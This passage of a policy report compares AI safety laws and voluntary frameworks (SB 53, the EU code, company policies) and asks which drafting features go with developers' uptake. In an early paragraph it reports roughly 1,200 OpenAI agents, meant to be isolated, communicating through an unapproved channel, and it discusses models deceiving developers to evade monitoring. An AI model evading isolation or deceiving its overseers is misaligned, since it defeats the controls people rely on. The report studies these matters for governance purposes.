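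The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, caused by unauthorised access to model weights or by loss of control of a model. Another requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. An attack on a software platform can be serious without causing any of these harms.

The remaining category, which doesn't require an injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe. This is closer to what happened, since roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated communicated through a channel it had not approved. But the category excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, and whether the incident demonstrated a materially increased risk is open to argument.

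The EU code has a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches, with a five-day deadline. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office, as the code required, but on California's reading of its own law, the company didn't have to report it to the state. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Newsom should have signed his earlier, stricter bill. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI now wanted California's rules to go beyond reporting.

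California sued OpenAI in November. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The office doesn't name a statute in its summary of the allegations, so it is too early to call this the first SB 53 case. The claim that OpenAI misled the public could fall under the law's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk or under consumer protection law. The claim about unsafe testing is harder to bring under SB 53 unless OpenAI's tests broke its own framework, because the law sets no general standard for safe testing.

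### Codifying what companies already did

SB 53 passed after Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists what SB 53 left out of the earlier bill.

| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down completely | No requirement |
| Before training | Safety protocols and security must be in place | Duties fall mostly at release |
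| Outside checks | An independent audit every year | Developers disclose how far outsiders took part |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

For a model that cost $100 million in computing power, the old bill would have allowed a $10 million penalty for a first violation and $30 million for the next.

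CSIS found that the modest bills were the ones that became law, and the history of one clause illustrates this. In July 2025, California legislators amended SB 53 to require developers to hire an outside evaluator, then removed the requirement before the final vote. New York legislators also dropped such a requirement from their bill after fierce opposition. Both states still required a safety framework, which the leading companies already had.

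In SB 53, California's legislature found that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that their reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. Anthropic endorsed the bill partly because it would "formalize practices" that the company and many others already followed.

The law can change what other companies do even where it copies the practices of the most careful ones. For a model above the threshold, a missing model card like Grok 4's or a late one like Gemini 2.5 Pro's would now be a violation. The law also added duties that earlier policies generally did not impose, such as regular reports to the state on risks from internal use. These duties may have changed companies' work more than the public frameworks did, but this is hard to check because the reports are confidential. The state will publish anonymised totals for safety incidents and whistleblower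 reports each year from 2027.

Anthropic also argues for codification on the grounds that developers can no longer quietly abandon these practices when competition intensifies. This is right about publishing a framework and a report with each release. It is less convincing about the commitments inside the framework, which a company may rewrite at any time if it gives a reason. The duty to explain is still useful because it would cover material changes like those Google DeepMind and xAI made in 2025.

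### An incentive to promise less

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher draws on the Midas Project's research to argue that making a company's commitments legally binding gives it a reason to weaken them. Her main example is Anthropic, whose scaling policy contains detailed but voluntary commitments. The company's compliance framework is legally binding, but in her account it sets risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. She writes that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because the company designed it to be easy to pass.

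xAI's experience shows why a lawyer might advise a company to avoid numbers. In August 2025 it published a rule against deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Anyone could see the conflict. Under SB 53, the same sentence in a large developer's framework could lead to a lawsuit.

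A similar problem arose at Google, but a breach is harder for outsiders to prove because Google's framework calls for new tests after a "material increase in performance" without setting a number for "material". In February 2026 Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first said its existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, then added that it had run further safety tests. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects the new Deep Think had been running on that model.

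OpenAI's May framework also fits the pattern. Three months after the argument over the Preparedness Framework's wording, OpenAI named the May document as its legal framework instead and qualified its use of tiers with "where appropriate and practicable". Although some of its promises are weak, the new document is broader than the old one because it also covers loss of control and manipulation. OpenAI also needed a public summary for the EU and may have wanted one document for both purposes.

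There are other reasons to doubt that SB 53 is the main cause of weak text. Companies were already writing "may" and deleting thresholds before it took effect, when nobody could fine them for a breach. The penalty is also too small to give a rich company much reason to change its wording. Bad publicity, or the use of a violation as evidence in a larger lawsuit, would probably worry its lawyers more. Keeping two documents also has an advantage, since Anthropic might have cut its scaling policy further if every promise in it had become enforceable. The disadvantage is that nobody can sue Anthropic under SB 53 merely for failing to follow the more ambitious scaling policy, though the law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk still applies to that document.

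Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* criticises SB 53 for providing only "disclosure of intentions", with no compulsory audits and no ban on releasing an unsafe model. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has argued that the lack of detailed requirements is a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to choose the best standards. Gallagher accepts much of Ball's argument but wants an independent expert body to write the standards, as one does for company accounts. This seems better than asking legislators to set test scores, although no such body exists yet for AI.

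### Checking the frameworks, in California and elsewhere

The theory behind SB 53 is that the state should trust companies to design their own safety practices, then verify what they say about them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, examines how California could do this. It treats several basic choices as still open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also calls for a stronger system for evaluating models and for the government to receive enough information about serious incidents.

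The amount of detail the state requires in a framework may matter most. The law requires a company to describe its approach to thresholds but sets no test for an adequate description. If the state accepts a page of generalities, auditors can later check only whether the company followed them. By January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions of frontier models and developers, which could change who the law covers.

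Other states have copied the basic design. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, according to Kodama and Chen, requires more detailed frameworks than California's law and incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois has gone further by approving SB 315, which makes outside evaluation compulsory, according to CSIS. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed building federal law on the California, New York and Illinois models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Its support for a set of laws that includes compulsory outside evaluation is a little surprising, given how hard that requirement was to pass in California and New York. The Illinois rule should also make it easier to tell whether the law changed what developers did, because those that had never used outside evaluators would have to start.

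## Which drafting features go with uptake

SB 53 generally gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while the OECD's principles set no deadlines. Wording like this is one of the few things drafters fully control, so it matters whether it affects what developers do.

The table compares twelve of the main documents by their central request to developers. "Yes" means that the document includes the feature. "Partly" means that it does so for only some of the request, or tells the company to fill it in. The uptake column gives the highest level of uptake that public evidence shows for at least one developer, with an example. The last column grades the evidence that the document caused that example as strong if wording, records or timing point to the document and no other explanation fits as well, moderate if another explanation could account for much of the change, and weak if the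 developer's action merely matches the request.

| Document | Specific | Owner | Deadline | Criterion | Outside check | Legal force | Highest uptake shown | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles, 2019 | No | No | No | No | None | None | None among developers | None |
| NIST framework, 2023 | Partly | Partly | No | No | None | None | Endorsement: claims of alignment | Weak |
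| ISO/IEC 42001, 2023 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Auditing firm | None | Practice: audited routines | Weak |
| Hiroshima questionnaire, 2025 | Yes | No | No | No | None | None | Practice: better coordination between departments | Moderate |
| Model card paper, 2018 | Yes | No | Yes | No | None | None | Publication: cards in the paper's format | Strong |
| Transparency index, from 2023 | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Researchers score disclosure | None | Publication: new facts in 2024 | Strong |
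| White House commitments, 2023 | Partly | No | No | No | None | None | Practice: joining a content-marking body | Moderate |
| US testing agreements, 2024 | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Government tester | None | Practice: tests before release | Moderate |
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 to February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Procedure only | None | Practice: stricter filters | Strong |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | None | None | Publication: the February 2025 frameworks | Strong |
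| EU code, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | AI Office | Backed by the AI Act | Practice: OpenAI's complaints channel | Strong |
| SB 53, 2025 | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | State can sue | Law | Publication: Anthropic's compliance framework | Strong |

These codes are this report's own judgements about a few prominent documents, made with the outcomes already known. They can therefore suggest explanations but are not a statistical test.

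All five documents with a clear deadline have strong attribution. The only other document that does is the transparency index, which asks for reports in rounds. But deadlines don't go with higher uptake. Only two of the five documents with deadlines have an example of changed practice, compared with four of the other seven, including the vague White House commitments.

Part of the link between deadlines and attribution comes from the method. An investigator can compare a deadline with the dates of a company's actions, and can search for unusual wording. A vague principle that changed an engineer's mind would provide neither a date nor distinctive wording to trace, so it would get a low grade however much influence it had.

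### Specific wording and commercial benefit

Comparing clauses within one document avoids some of these problems, because the signatories and the lack of penalties are the same for every clause. Wang and colleagues drew 30 questions from the White House commitments, which makes this comparison possible.

| What a company had to show | Wording of the request | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| A report on its model's capabilities | Specific | 16 of 16 |
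| A report on uses to avoid | Specific | 15 of 16 |
| Work that advances AI safety research | Vague | 12 of 16 |
| Sharing information with other companies | Fairly vague | 9 of 16 |
| A bounty or contest for finding flaws, and one that covers AI systems (two questions) | Specific | 11 of 32 |
| Red-teaming for every risk the text lists | Specific | 2 of 16 |
| Sharing non-public information with government | Fairly vague | 2 of 16 |
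| Initiatives that help citizens understand AI | Vague | 0 of 16 |

Specific requests were among both the most and the least followed. Every company reported what its model could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. The request for bounties was about as specific as any in the text, yet companies averaged 34.4% on it and eight of them scored zero. A bounty costs money, requires staff to check the reports, and pays outsiders to find embarrassing faults. Some companies' policies also left outside researchers worried that they could face legal action for looking for faults.

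Companies earned 35 of 64 points (55%) on the vaguest commitment, which covers research into societal risks, compared with 34.4% on the bounty commitment. Some of that gap comes from the lenient scoring of vague promises, so the bounty score is better evidence of what companies had done.

Scores varied widely within the information-sharing commitment. All 16 companies belonged to a forum for sharing information, but only because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Seven could show that a forum shared information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic, 12.5% of the group, could show that they gave non-public information to the government, and they passed because of their 2024 testing agreements with the institute. Those agreements named a tester, which gave the companies specific evidence to cite for a loosely worded commitment. The 12.5% may be too low, though,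 because the scorers excluded press reports, such as Politico's on the access Google DeepMind gave the British institute.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. That would help people check whether companies kept their promises, but the bounty scores suggest that it would not, by itself, make companies keep promises that require them to give something up.

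### Named officers

Few safety frameworks name a senior person whose job is to manage risk. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on whether the company had an executive risk officer, and eight scored 0%. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, while Cohere, G42 and Microsoft scored 25% for less clearly defined roles. Seven of the twelve, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, also scored 0% on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest on internal audit, at 50%, but its framework does not make clear whether its auditors review AI risks or only check that staff followed procedure.

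Companies were much more willing to describe how they make decisions than to appoint someone to challenge those decisions. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for their rules on whether to go ahead with a model, but seven scored 10% or less for having anyone who can challenge management. OpenAI scored highest on this second measure, at 50%. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leaders can decide without it, and the company's board can reverse their decisions.

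Companies could narrow these gaps without new science. Stelling and colleagues point out that banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk officers and auditors, whereas nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks from AI. A framework that combined the industry's best governance provisions would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%, the largest such difference in the study. The obstacle is more likely that executives would lose some authority by appointing an independent risk officer. However, the scores cover only published text, and a company may have a risk officer whom its framework doesn't mention.

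It is unclear whether a named officer has ever changed a decision. Anthropic's officer approves decisions on training and release and oversees how the company carries out its policy, including whether the work gets enough resources. Holden Karnofsky credits the policy and the officer's role with getting busy teams to finish the safeguards against biological misuse. This is evidence that the role helped with work the company had already agreed to do. No developer seems to have published a case in which such an officer blocked a release that other executives wanted. OpenAI's advisory group reviewed the disputed evidence on GPT-5.3-Codex, and the release went ahead. Successful objections may well have stayed private, since a company has little reason to disclose that its staff thought a model was unsafe.

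Publishers can also name who is responsible for compliance instead of describing what was done to comply. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined 1,394 cards on Hugging Face that refer to the EU AI Act, about a month after some of its transparency duties began to apply. In 1,128 of them (81%), the reference was a short statement about compliance or responsibility, mostly covering who had to comply rather than how they had done so. Some publishers may have complied without mentioning the Act, so the figure doesn't measure compliance.

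### Dates and thresholds

Deadlines have worked best for documents that a company could finish by itself. The Seoul deadline prompted companies to publish several frameworks within about a week of the date, and Anthropic has so far published its risk reports on time. In both cases, outsiders could tell whether a company had met its deadline just by checking its website.

A deadline does little to improve the quality of what developers produce. Both SB 53 and the EU code set deadlines for explaining changes to a safety framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers and examined how well the companies' own explanations covered the changes. For the eight revisions that came with any explanation, a reader could not fully identify 64% of the important changes from that explanation. For about half of those changes, the company mentioned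 the general subject but not what had changed.

Anthropic explained its reasons for version 3.0 at length, but Zhu counted 86 important changes and found 27 that the explanation did not mention even in general terms. One of these removed a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. A marked-up copy of the old text would have shown every change. Anthropic has published one for most of its revisions, but not for this one.

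The new legal deadlines have not obviously helped. Readers could not fully identify 60% of the changes in the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect, and 67% in the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show a trend, and the figures depend on one researcher's judgement, with AI models doing the first round of coding and the repeat checks. But the result makes sense, because a company can justify a revision on time without listing what it changed.

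Thresholds have been much less reliable than dates. Anthropic's threshold for AI research specified an exact number, a doubling of the pace of progress, but well-informed people still disagreed about whether the company had crossed it. An exact number helps only if someone can measure what it refers to. The transparency index avoids this problem because its indicators concern published facts, which anyone can look up.

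Exact numbers make influence easier to trace. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 100% and the South Korean company Naver 90% for stating how often they would test their models, while seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. Naver promised tests every three months, or whenever performance increased sixfold. Anthropic's original policy had also required tests every three months and used a sixfold margin, so Naver probably borrowed from it, directly or through another document.

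### Evidence from larger samples

Most AI governance documents written before 2020 publicly mention no mechanism for enforcement or implementation. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* reports that about 30% of the 634 soft-law programmes in Gutierrez and Marchant's database, which covers 2001 to 2019, mention one. The definition of a mechanism is broad and includes employee training and internal committees as well as checks by outsiders. *Soft law 2.0*, an article on the same data, reports that 79% of the programmes were principles, recommendations or strategies, and only 16 were certification schemes or similar voluntary programmes. The database doesn't record whether anyone followed the programmes, so it can't show whether those with a mechanism worked better.

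Research on the American chemical industry comes closer to answering that question. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied Responsible Care, which the industry's trade association ran. Its codes had several of the features that reformers now want for AI:

- They listed over 100 management practices.
- Each company had to assess its own progress every year.
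- The chief executive had to sign the assessment.

The codes set no pollution target. A company had to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes" but could choose how much to reduce them, and King and Lenox note that it might comply by using less office paper. Nobody outside the company had to check the assessment. The association could expel members but had never expelled one for failing to meet the requirements.

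Members cleaned up more slowly than other firms in comparisons between companies, and King and Lenox found no significant difference when they tracked each company over time. Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to be members, which is the opposite of the selection that probably raised the scores of the first White House signatories. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the same period, so the association could have wrongly taken credit for large improvements among its members.

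Firms outside the programme improved faster after it began than before, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to them. If so, comparing members with non-members understates what the programme achieved. An AI pledge could similarly affect developers that refuse to sign it.

Later studies of pollution also had unfavourable results. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used a larger sample than the pair's other analysis and estimated that belonging to the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants. However, their *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) found that membership made plants safer. Its main estimate was a fall of 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, or 69.3%. A second method gave a fall of only 0.66, which would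 be about 15% on the same baseline. Both methods found a benefit, but its size is very uncertain.

Commercial interest could explain why one programme reduced accidents but not pollution. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its staff, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. Accidents also damage competitors. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that the harm one chemical company's accident did to other companies grew after a major crisis and shrank once the industry began regulating itself. AI developers may similarly work harder to prevent failures that would quickly embarrass them than to prevent slower harms to the public.

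### Outside checks

Responsible Care needed an outside check, and in 2005 the industry made certification by outsiders compulsory. King later wrote, citing a federal government report, that research on the programme had a direct role in reforming it (*The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Tuck School of Business).

Third-party certification made little measurable difference in two studies of voluntary programmes. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents across 1,136 facilities. Either study could have missed a modest benefit, but both count against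 the idea that certification alone can make a weak programme strong.

Another certified standard, ISO 14001 for environmental management, did better. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* examined thousands of American factories and found that the standard attracted companies that were already cleaner than average and led them to improve further. ISO/IEC 42001 is the nearest equivalent for AI, since it also certifies how a company manages itself. The comparison is encouraging but loose. Researchers could compare certified factories with the rest because regulators already required factories to report their toxic emissions, but nobody has a similar record of the harm that AI developers cause or prevent.

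The nuclear industry's experience suggests that outside checks work better when someone can act on the results. American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls the institute "an unusually effective case of industry self-regulation" but stresses that federal regulators provided an important check. According to King and Lenox, the institute twice gave its assessment of a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which then inspected and in one case ordered a shutdown. Cooperation was also easier than in the chemical industry because there were fewer companies and they competed less.

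The EU's arrangement is the closest to this in AI, because the AI Office receives the companies' reports and can restrict a model. It has not yet restricted one, and it is unclear whether developers expect it to.

### Cost, prior practice and expected law

Existing practice sometimes explains uptake better than a document's wording does. The White House clause on marking AI-generated content was loosely worded, but it had the highest average score of the eight commitments, even excluding companies that passed by default. Several companies had begun the work before they signed. A precise clause on the same subject would probably have scored well too, and its score might have been wrongly attributed to its wording.

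Cost and commercial benefit fit the pattern of White House scores better than specificity does, although no public figures show what each promise cost. They also fit Anthropic's history, since the company kept its expensive filters but gave up its general promise to pause, which could have cost it far more. But cost is not the only factor, because a policy with a named owner and a clear trigger led Anthropic to use the filters even though its customers disliked them.

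Expected regulation is harder to separate from drafting features because the two often occur together. The EU code has nearly all the features in the table, but it is also backed by a regulator that can impose large fines. If developers follow it closely, the wording may explain little of that. *Soft law 2.0* gives an older example, in which video game publishers created a rating system to keep the government from interfering. A company trying to avoid regulation has reason to write something that looks precise, whether or not it intends to change much.

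Anthropic's original policy is the best example of detailed drafting without a law behind it, but it is unusual because the company wrote it for itself. Anthropic could be precise about safeguards it knew it could build, and it left the more distant levels undefined. A government drafting for 16 companies with different businesses doesn't know which safeguards each can build.

### When precise promises put companies off

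Precise and costly requests may attract fewer companies. Jennifer Nash, who studied environmental codes written by trade associations, observes that firms can benefit from much of an association's work, such as its lobbying, without joining. A demanding code therefore gives members a reason to leave. She found demanding codes mainly in industries that the public distrusted or thought inherently unsafe, where companies had more to gain from being seen to act.

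Stricter AI documents have had lower uptake in some cases but not others. When the transparency index made its questions stricter in 2025, a much smaller share of companies agreed to write a report, though the researchers had also approached a different set of companies. But the EU code had 26 signatories within a month, more than the much looser White House commitments ever had. Legal backing seems to have made up for the code's extra burden, because a company that refused to sign still had to comply with the AI Act and so saved less work by staying out.

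Some demanding proposals, such as California's vetoed SB 1047, fail before companies could refuse to follow them. Comparing only finished documents leaves these cases out, which makes precise drafting look safer than it is.

Companies can also sign or publish a precise promise and weaken it later. Of the 306 changes that Zhu traced in existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. That figure excludes 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. With those included, additions and improvements slightly outnumber the losses, but a new promise does not necessarily make up for the loss of an old one. OpenAI promised in its first framework to "continue to enable external research and government access", but in its second it left outside evaluation to its own discretion.

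Companies repeatedly removed numbers from their thresholds in these revisions. Zhu sorted commitments by subject, not precision, so the study can't show that exact promises were more likely to be dropped than vague ones. Weakening is also easier to detect in an exact promise, because a reader can see that a number has been removed. Companies were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. Readers could not fully identify 70% of the weakened commitments from a company's own explanation, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. When Google DeepMind dropped the figure of twice the 2020–2024 rate from its threshold for AI research, it said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.
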